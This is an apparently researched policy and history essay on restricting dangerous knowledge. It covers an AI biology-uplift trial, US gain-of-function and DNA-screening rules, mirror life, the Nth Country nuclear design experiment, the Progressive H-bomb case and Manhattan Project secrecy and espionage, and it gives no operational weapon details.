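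Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect of AI could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of the success rate. They had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

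The low completion rates support the view that skill is a serious obstacle, but more than half of the beginners managed to grow cells without personal instruction, which specialists had thought the task depended on heavily. In one respect, the real obstacle is probably greater than the trial suggests, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to combine the steps into a complete project.

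These results come from mid-2025 models, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. It is good evidence that AI had not made laboratory skill irrelevant by the summer of 2025, but a poor guide to how long that will last.

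### Deciding before the experiment

The US government has since shifted its main decision from whether to publish a paper to whether the experiment should be done. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. NIH told its researchers in May and June how it would carry out the order, and the permanent rules followed in July 2026.

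The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. These include making an agent more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment and re-creating an extinct one. Earlier policies relied largely on lists of pathogens, but officials must now judge each project's risk. If a project might lead to one of the outcomes, an independent review body must advise on it before an agency can fund it. Scientists who produce a prohibited result by accident must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

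In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against such experiments, welcomes the policy and says it rules out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The ban on re-creating extinct agents would presumably also cover horsepox, but only if the government funded the work. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such work in the United States would require legislation. The policy also leaves publication mostly to the journals, which "could consider" stricter reviews.

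The experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. That risk comes from deciding before the research is done. In 2012 the board could read the results and conclude that they might help to monitor bird flu, but an agency that refuses to fund an experiment never learns what it would have shown. The policy does allow the development of vaccines and other medical products, so much will depend on how reviewers distinguish that work from restricted research. Agencies had until about 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

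### A bottleneck at the DNA supplier

Governments can also try to make the materials harder to get. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which can check both the order and the customer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 prompted the first steps towards screening, and how firms voluntarily began to use screening software a few years later. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders, but it relied on the suppliers' own assurances that they did so.

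A stricter policy followed on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that NIST, a federal standards agency, has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that approved software has authorised.

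These rules apply only to people who receive federal research money, so private laboratories and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports the views of three American specialists. Drew Endy calls the change real progress but doubts whether NIST will get enough money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt thinks the policy will make misuse harder, though he worries about orders too short to be covered. Gigi Gronvall points out that the rules do not cover machines already in use and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. She would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

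Legislation could close the largest gap. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would require all gene-synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, and the House has a related bill. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting such a requirement, as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to want this, since they now compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks. An American law would not bind foreign laboratories, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening anyway to sell in the United States.

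### Withholding data from AI models

The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The White House will instead set up a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology. If someone wants to make an agent designed this way, the ordinary rules apply.

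Some scientists want to restrict the data used to train biological AI models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from a wide range of organisms, left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Researchers writing in *Science* in February 2026 proposed grading biological data by risk, much as laboratories are graded by the organisms they handle, and restricting access only to a small, especially dangerous part. Such limits are likely to work best for data that nobody has released yet, because someone could download an open-weight model and train it further on public data that its developers left out.

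### Mirror life

Scientists have the best chance of withholding a capability before anybody has it. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout, but no such organism exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating one and published a 299-page technical report explaining why.

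Immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might therefore evade both and spread through people, animals and plants. Among other disadvantages, it could use fewer nutrients. British government advisers have noted that its reversed structure might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Settling the matter by experiment would require making a mirror bacterium.

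The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several members of the group had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until they analysed the risks. They estimated that the ability to create such organisms was at least a decade away and would require large investments. They asked scientists not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to support attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. Research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, could continue.

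The American policy of July 2026 adopts part of this request by counting the creation of mirror organisms as prohibited gain-of-function research. Private and foreign funders can still pay for it. Still, restraint is much easier here than it was with bird flu or horsepox. There is no finished paper to suppress and no team with results that depend on publishing one. Most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules, so giving up the organisms would sacrifice few of them. The work also requires large investments, so funders can hold it back by refusing to pay, but they will lose that power if the work becomes cheap.

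## Is the design of a nuclear weapon still a secret?

Biologists consider withholding findings because the materials for misusing them are fairly easy to get. The material for nuclear weapons is scarce, yet governments also keep the designs secret. The United States does so under an unusually broad law. In the 1960s, one of its weapons laboratories tried to find out how much protection that secrecy still provided.

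### The Nth Country Experiment

France became the fourth nuclear power when it tested its first bomb in 1960. American analysts then began to write about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of other countries would follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

The next spring the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how hard it would be for such a country to design a bomb. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the project tested whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, released several papers on the project in January 2025. Government reviewers had blacked out almost all the technical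 content, but the papers still show clearly how the experiment worked.

Livermore began the experiment with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Dobson had studied radioactive decay, Pipkorn solids and Selden liquid helium. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes the three physicists as typical of those the laboratory hired, who arrived with no training in the main branches of physics that weapons designers use and knew little even about reactors. James Frank was a veteran designer who edited the laboratory's reports on the project.

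The physicists had to design an explosive with a "militarily significant" yield (the energy it releases). Nobody gave them a figure. The proposal said only that a few such weapons should significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations.

The physicists could read anything unclassified and ask Livermore's staff to run calculations and experiments using only published techniques. The staff gave them the results of the calculations but not the computer programs, and volunteered nothing. Frank compared the staff to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road does go to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way. A committee oversaw the work and communicated with the physicists only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions couldn't give hints.

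An imaginary national treasury ruled that the country could afford only one fissile material. The team chose plutonium, although they admitted they could have finished a uranium bomb design much sooner. They thought plutonium offered more room for later improvement and found the harder problem more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results. A country in a hurry would therefore probably need less time than the team took.

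They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and submitted the final one in December 1966. The work took about three person-years, almost half of it spent writing the final report and other documents. In April 1967 the laboratory's test group gave them the hypothetical results of exploding their device. The committee threw a small party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club", a reference to the five countries that then had nuclear weapons.

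The designers considered the bomb "credible without a test". Dobson and Selden then briefed government agencies, including the CIA and the State Department. A State Department notice for one briefing described the result as a workable design. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

### How far the result goes

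The experiment covered only the design, and nothing was built. Livermore excluded the production of fissile material, which it called the first major technical problem, as well as engineering and fabrication. According to an estimate in one appendix, the plants to make the plutonium would typically cost $60 million and take several hundred people and about $10 million a year to run. Three person-years of physics cost very little by comparison, just as Los Alamos accounted for a small part of the cost of the Manhattan Project.

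The three physicists also had advantages that a small country might lack. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory selected its postdoctoral researchers strictly and these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also had skilled people to run their calculations and experiments. Despite strict rules, the physicists recorded possible security leaks both at the laboratory and in published work. Reviewers have blacked out the descriptions of these possible leaks, so outsiders can't judge whether they made a difference.

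The team had far less experience and far fewer colleagues than the wartime designers at Los Alamos. But they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. The experiment therefore shows how much the public record contained by the mid-1960s, not how easily three newcomers could have designed a bomb in 1942.

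The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the design would have worked as the team expected. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) went back to the laboratory's summary report and found no sign that anyone except the three physicists thought it would. The reviewers' calculations, made with better computer programs, disagreed with the team's figures, and the reviewers thought the team was too confident in the yield it expected. Frank's remark about an impressive bang reached the public only as Dobson's memory of a conversation more than thirty years earlier, and "the same order of magnitude" covers a wide range. Wellerstein's hunch was that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), and that citing the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design is unwarranted.

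The papers released in 2025 weaken part of this case. In the briefing, Frank tells officials that the experiment was successful and that this fact is unclassified. So the laboratory, as well as the physicists, judged the design a success at the time. But the papers do not disclose the yield or explain how the laboratory defined success. Frank and the reviewers could both be right, because a design could explode with military effect and still perform well below its designers' prediction.

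Wellerstein's broader point still holds. American and Soviet designers trust their weapons because they can check their equations against thousands of test explosions. A country working from published papers may have a good design but be unable to tell that it is good. A terrorist might not care, since even an explosion below one kiloton could kill many people. But Wellerstein thinks a terrorist would have little reason to attempt such a complicated design.

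The physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it. This much more powerful weapon uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion. Its design became the subject of the best-known legal dispute about nuclear secrecy.

### Secret from birth

Nuclear weapons information counts as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, a rule lawyers call "born secret" or "born classified". *Open-Source Nukes*, a 2025 law journal article by Muth, quotes the legal definition, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing fissile material and on using it to generate energy. The only exception is data the government has removed from the category. Read literally, the law makes even a bomb design that someone works out alone at home a government secret.

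Congress adopted the rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The original bill was liberal about scientific research, but while Congress was debating it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Legislators then toughened the section on "Dissemination of Information" and renamed it "Control of Information". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the rule.

The three physicists at Livermore needed high-level security clearances before they had invented anything, because the law would make their work secret as they wrote it. Somebody joked that their briefing should be labeled "Unclassified-Restricted Data", since it was legally secret although every source was public.

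For the first three decades, the government rarely needed a court to enforce the rule against publishers. In 1950 it objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe for *Scientific American*. The magazine reluctantly changed the article and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed.

### The Progressive case

*The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, was less cooperative. In 1978 its editors commissioned a freelance journalist, Howard Morland, to write about the secrecy around nuclear weapons production. They hoped that explaining the weapons would improve public debate and promote disarmament.

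Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, visits to weapons plants and interviews with government employees. The Department of Energy, which runs the weapons programme, had approved the visits, and he usually explained who he was and what he wanted. He had no clearance and never saw a classified weapons document. An employee may still have accidentally told him something secret, so part of his account may not have come from public sources.

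One draft reached George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For years he had challenged his graduate students to design a workable hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. He urged the magazine not to publish and, when the editors refused, sent the draft to the department. In March 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop publication.

American courts are very reluctant to stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to do so for the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not shown that the harm would be serious enough. One justice wrote that the harm would have to be direct, immediate and irreparable.

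Judge Robert Warren held that Morland's article met this standard and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government had argued only that publication would substantially increase the risk of other countries getting hydrogen bombs, or getting them sooner. Warren evidently thought the possible disaster was large enough to justify a ban, even though it was uncertain whether, or how soon, it would happen.

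The defence argued that the information was already public. A physicist at Argonne, one of the department's own laboratories, swore that any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the hydrogen bomb's inventors. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union then found detailed reports on hydrogen bombs on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake. Warren ruled in June that the mistake did not put the reports in the public domain, and he kept the ban in place.

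By then the lawsuit was causing leaks. A group of Argonne scientists complained to a senator that the government's sworn statements had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. The department classified their letter, but a student newspaper in California printed it anyway. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had meanwhile run a competition to design a hydrogen bomb. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the department classified. In August he wrote to another senator explaining what he had deduced from public sources, and a Wisconsin newspaper published the letter on 16 September.

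The government then dropped the case, saying the information was already public. *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979. Morland published corrections a month later, based partly on what he had learned during the case.

The government dropped the case, so the appeals court never decided whether Warren had been right. Nobody knows whether the government may forbid people to publish weapons information they worked out themselves from public sources, or whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Two congressional subcommittees held hearings on the case but left the rule unchanged, and in 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over what the magazine or the student newspaper had published. The rule remains in force, and a similar rule for AI research would have the same uncertain legal standing.

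The case provides little evidence of how dangerous the article was. Whether any country has built a working hydrogen bomb since 1979 is disputed, and a country that wants one needs a fission bomb first. The case provides much better evidence of how hard the rule is to enforce, because the government can't object to a correct guess without confirming it. If officials had ignored Morland, his readers would have had an amateur's unconfirmed theory that contained some mistakes.

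### Is secrecy about design futile?

Karl Muth, who teaches at the University of Chicago and Northwestern University, argues against trying to keep basic designs secret. He believes the world's protection from nuclear weapons comes from the scarcity and careful custody of fissile material. Knowledge spreads every year, but uranium does not become more common or much easier to enrich. Muth compares the current policy to trying to keep the microwave oven, another invention of the 1940s, secret forever.

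Muth goes further than most critics of secrecy and proposes an online archive of tested, safe designs for fairly low-yield fission weapons, somewhat behind the state of the art. Governments determined to have a bomb would not need to experiment in secret, possibly near populated areas, or build weapons that might go off by accident. His model is the three-point seat belt, which a Volvo engineer invented in 1959. Volvo patented it but let every manufacturer use it free of charge. Muth would keep strict controls on the ingredients and accepts that some newer design features may deserve secrecy.

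Muth's evidence is mostly historical. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists warned the government in the Franck Report that the United States could not keep the bomb a secret weapon for its exclusive use for more than a few years, because foreign scientists knew the underlying facts. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. France has since disclosed some of its early designs. Muth also mentions two teenagers who built nuclear devices, but neither device was a bomb, so they are weak evidence about weapons design.

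The Nth Country Experiment is better evidence for Muth's view, but it also gives reason to doubt his remedy. If the published record already gives a country everything it needs, an official archive would add little. Muth expects it to add a good deal, because governments could skip the tests. He acknowledges that a country with little test data finds it very hard to predict how powerful its weapons will be. An archive of tested designs would provide the confidence that, by Wellerstein's account, the Livermore team had no grounds for. If that confidence is enough to make a country give up testing, secrecy still protects something valuable. Nuclear tests also alert other governments, so a programme without them would be harder to notice.

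### Is a printed design enough?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi put much more weight on tacit knowledge. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their 1995 research, they compare such knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which children don't learn from a list of instructions. On their view, a country that has a bomb design on paper cannot yet make a bomb.

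The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected that obtaining the fissile material would be the difficult part. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel prize, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

The countries that tried to copy the bomb had trouble too. Despite stolen plans, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, the Soviet Union took slightly longer than the United States had. Britain also tried to copy the American plutonium bomb. Although several British scientists had worked on the original, Britain took longer than the Manhattan Project had and ended up with a significantly different design. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it wanted, but its engineers still needed time to learn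 how to operate it. By its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had not worked out how to produce fissile material or how to design a weapon.

These delays can't be attributed to missing skill alone, since the Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry and Iraq was struggling with its material as well as its design. The British case is stronger evidence in one respect, because Britain had people who had taken part in the original work and they still ran into many practical problems.

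MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. The laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate explosions, but the designers insisted that human judgement was still needed. Designers have a professional interest in believing this, but the reviewers' criticism of the Nth Country team is consistent with it, since the team had been too sure of its own figures.

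In another respect, the experiment fits less well with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Three beginners with no designer to teach them produced a design that a weapons laboratory considered a success. This suggests that designing a fission bomb on paper takes much less tacit knowledge than making one. Frank told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that transferring knowledge and understanding was much harder. The experiment could not fully test that claim, because Livermore's staff supplied the practical skill whenever the team needed experimental work.

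MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that, because of this reliance on skill, nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. After a long period of disarmament, a government could build them again, but it would have to repeat much of the original learning. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) develops the idea and treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, which also includes materials and institutions.

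### Where the two positions meet

Muth reaches different conclusions from MacKenzie and Spinardi, but none of them thinks secrecy about basic designs is the main reason nuclear weapons are rare, and all three want governments to guard fissile material closely. Muth also cites MacKenzie and Spinardi's paper for the claim that important design knowledge resides mainly in people. That claim is in tension with his archive, since drawings on a website would convey little of what those people know.

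MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they found nothing to rule out the possibility that people willing to take short cuts could put together a crude weapon reasonably quickly. South Africa did this to some extent. Its programme was small and covert, but American intelligence could follow it in reasonable detail.

Muth regards building a weapon as simple 1940s engineering once somebody has the fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi think it is a craft that takes years to learn well, though people can do it badly much sooner. The evidence favours MacKenzie and Spinardi's view for a government that wants dependable weapons, but it is much closer to Muth's for someone who would settle for a single crude explosion.

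I think that makes his archive a bad idea, even if he is right about what protects the world. A free design would save a government that makes its own fissile material only a little of the total effort, but it would save thieves who had stolen the material a much larger share of their remaining work. Later in life, Selden thought a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon if it had a lot of resources and was "really technically savvy". The National Security Archive, which usually presses for more disclosure and has appealed some of the deletions in these papers, also finds it hard to fault the government for giving weapons designs special protection.

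## How well did the Manhattan Project keep its secrets?

The three physicists at Livermore could draw on twenty years of published work. But during the war, the managers of the Manhattan Project had tried to hide both how to build a bomb and the fact that anyone was building one. A few physicists had begun trying to keep the subject quiet before the project existed.

### The physicists' voluntary silence

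Leo Szilard first proposed an agreement on secrecy in 1935, under which nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with one another. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes a cool reception. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought a chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the methods Szilard then had in mind.

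When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard tried again with Enrico Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" Both men believed they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a danger he thought unlikely and Szilard by assuming it was real and taking precautions. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might soon send a cable proposing restrictions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

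Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia University had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait.

Szilard's friends cabled a plan to Paris and London. Physicists would protect their careers by still submitting papers, which would establish who had made a discovery first, but journals would delay printing them to keep the findings secret. Copies would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. The editor of the *Physical Review* and a rival group in Washington also agreed, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

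Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science, and his team, which expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, might struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power if others published first. As far as they could tell, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, since neither Fermi nor Bohr had written to support it. They also doubted that papers passing between four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union. In addition, an American news service had wrongly reported that researchers in Washington had already announced the French result. In the US government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the physicist Henry Smyth attributed the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*. But the French cable mentions the news report, which supports Weart's version.

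Columbia then published too. A second French paper, on 22 April, estimated how many neutrons each fission releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany responded by alerting their governments. Szilard had come close to an agreement, but it failed because one leading laboratory refused.

British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission once the war began, but the Americans continued. In April 1940 Szilard could get no more from the US government than an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves. He had already held back his own calculations for a reactor, and he now pressed Columbia to withhold Fermi's measurement of graphite. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper on what became the plutonium route to the bomb, partly by implying that an official secrecy effort was under way.

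In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium without seeing its connection with fission. Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Meanwhile, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to submit papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on the subject, without government help. According to Bernstein's *Secrets*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, the Berkeley researchers who later identified plutonium withheld their findings from publication until 1946.

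Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's graphite measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because the Germans gave up on graphite after their own faulty measurement. But the Germans overlooked the correct Soviet figure, so they might have overlooked Fermi's too, although his name would have attracted more attention. Soviet physicists missed the Berkeley paper for three years and, according to Ord, found it only after their spies had reported on plutonium.

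### What the silence gave away

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague announced their discovery of spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without being struck by a neutron. No American responded. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes Igor Golovin, a biographer of the Soviet programme's head, who recalled that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

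In 1942 Flerov, by then an army lieutenant, came across recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon in secret. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes how he wrote to Stalin urging him to resume research and start building a bomb. In 1943 the army recalled Flerov from the front.

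Flerov's inference was correct, but his letter was not Moscow's first sign of foreign work on a bomb. Ord dates the Soviet inference from the journals to 1940, two years before Flerov wrote to Stalin. Soviet intelligence also had better evidence than missing articles. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviet Union, had sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret report on the feasibility of a bomb. By early 1942 several spies had reported that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on one. According to the archive's summary of a 1944 letter by Kurchatov, scientific director of the Soviet bomb programme, both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports had prompted Stalin to start a small effort around the end of 1942.

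### Groves's security system

American leaders put the Army in charge of the project in 1942 partly because they thought it was best able to enforce wartime secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who took command that September, had the bomb laboratory built at Los Alamos, a remote site in New Mexico, and surrounded its technical buildings with barbed wire. The Soviet laboratory, by contrast, was in Moscow. Ord relates that when a physicist got lost on his first visit and asked some children for directions, one told him it was "over the fence where they're making the atomic bomb".

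According to the Nuclear Museum, all of the project's more than 125,000 workers, from scientists to builders, had to sign a pledge of silence. Censors read the mail. Investigators checked employees' backgrounds and looked more closely at anyone whose record was incomplete or worrying, especially scientists who had recently arrived from countries under Axis control.

The project also acquired its own counterintelligence force, with eleven branch offices from New York to California. Its agents posed as electricians, gamblers and exterminators, and one worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, according to *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014).

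When security conflicted with progress on the bomb, Groves put the bomb first. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," he recalled. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, gives Robert Oppenheimer's appointment as the most notable example. Oppenheimer had donated to communist causes, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law had all been communists. In June 1943, a few months after Groves had chosen him to run Los Alamos, an Army investigator reported that he might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered his clearance in July anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later admitted that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him.

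Compartmentalisation kept most people at the production plants from knowing what they were helping to make. At Los Alamos, the colour of a badge indicated how much its wearer could learn:

| Badge | Typical holder | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Security details | Could enter technical areas but learn nothing classified |
| Blue | Clerks, warehouse staff | Names, rosters and schedules, but nothing technical |
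| Red | Technicians, secretaries | Whatever their own job required, sometimes in depth |
| White | Scientists | Secret technical information as their work required |

Oppenheimer relaxed compartmentalization for white-badge holders by inviting them all to a weekly colloquium. He wanted the scientists to understand the whole problem, because the parts of a bomb have to work together and someone in one group might solve another group's problem. This also meant that a spy among them could learn about much more than his own task.

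Stricter rules would not have stopped every leak. David Greenglass, a machinist, knew little about the bomb as a whole, but he worked on the explosive components that make implosion possible and passed details of them to the Soviet Union.

### Who found out?

Counterintelligence agents investigated more than 1,500 cases in which someone had passed classified information to an unauthorised person. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. These figures come from a volume of the project's official history that the Department of Energy released in 2014, as reported in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that campaigns against excessive secrecy.

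Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, for instance, several Protestant ministers in the South preached that the power of God was greater than the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who broke the rules usually received a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

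The number of investigations is a poor measure of how many secrets got out. It rises when agents look harder, includes investigations of trivial remarks, and leaves out spies whom nobody suspected. Aftergood quotes a page of the official history, written in 1944, which wrongly states that prompt action had prevented spies from passing on "any substantial amount of Project information".

| Kept from | Did they learn of the project before Hiroshima? | Did they obtain its results? |
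|---|---|---|
| Germany and Japan | Apparently not | Nothing significant is known |
| American public | Only scattered hints | No |
| US Congress | A few leaders, whom officials told | No |
| Soviet Union | Yes, by early 1942 | Yes, including the design of the plutonium bomb |

Stewart (2023), in *CIC Detachment Activates for Manhattan Project (18 DEC 1943)*, writes that neither Germany nor Japan knew about the project until the bombs fell. Stewart is a US Army historian describing an Army success, but Ord also finds that German and Japanese spies seem to have accomplished little. It is unclear how hard they tried, so weak spying may explain this result as much as strong security does.

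Groves badly wanted to keep the project secret from Congress because he feared that politicians would cut off its funding or subject him to long investigations after the war. Wellerstein counts this among the main aims of the secrecy and judges it a success. When Congress held postwar hearings on atomic spying, Groves argued that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal people. That helps explain why they pursued country preachers but missed a Soviet agent on the scientific staff.

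### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist Party activist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. He joined the British bomb programme in May 1941 and was soon passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. After Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 to pool their work, he went to the United States with the British mission, the scientists Britain sent to join the American project. He was at Los Alamos from August 1944 until August 1946 and worked on implosion.

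The Americans relied on the British to vet Fuchs. Groves accepted the British government's assurance that it had cleared the members of its mission. MI5, the British security service, had received reports of Fuchs's communist past but had not thought them serious enough to keep him out of secret work. A German refugee hired directly by the Americans would probably have faced one of their more thorough background checks. Groves wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that he could not have insisted on controlling British security without insulting his main ally.

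An American investigation might not have kept Fuchs out either. It could have discovered that he had been a communist, but Groves employed Oppenheimer despite knowing similar things about him. Groves might have been less forgiving of Fuchs, who was less important, but implosion was an urgent problem and few people could help with it.

Fuchs gave sketches of the plutonium bomb to Harry Gold, a courier for Soviet intelligence. By October 1945 the Soviets had a very detailed description of the bomb from Fuchs, who had also told them about methods of separating uranium.

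Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest physicist on the project. In October 1944, aged 19, he approached the Soviets in New York and offered to help them. According to Ord, he gave them a detailed description of the implosion bomb and of how to purify plutonium.

OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific documents, says Hall's information supplemented and confirmed what Fuchs supplied. The confirmation was valuable because Soviet leaders worried that the Americans might be feeding them false designs, and two spies who did not know about each other were unlikely to pass on the same one.

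Several others spied for the Soviet Union, including Greenglass at Los Alamos, George Koval at Oak Ridge and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada who handed over small samples of uranium. Another Los Alamos spy, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. By one Soviet estimate, the stolen material totaled 10,000 typewritten pages.

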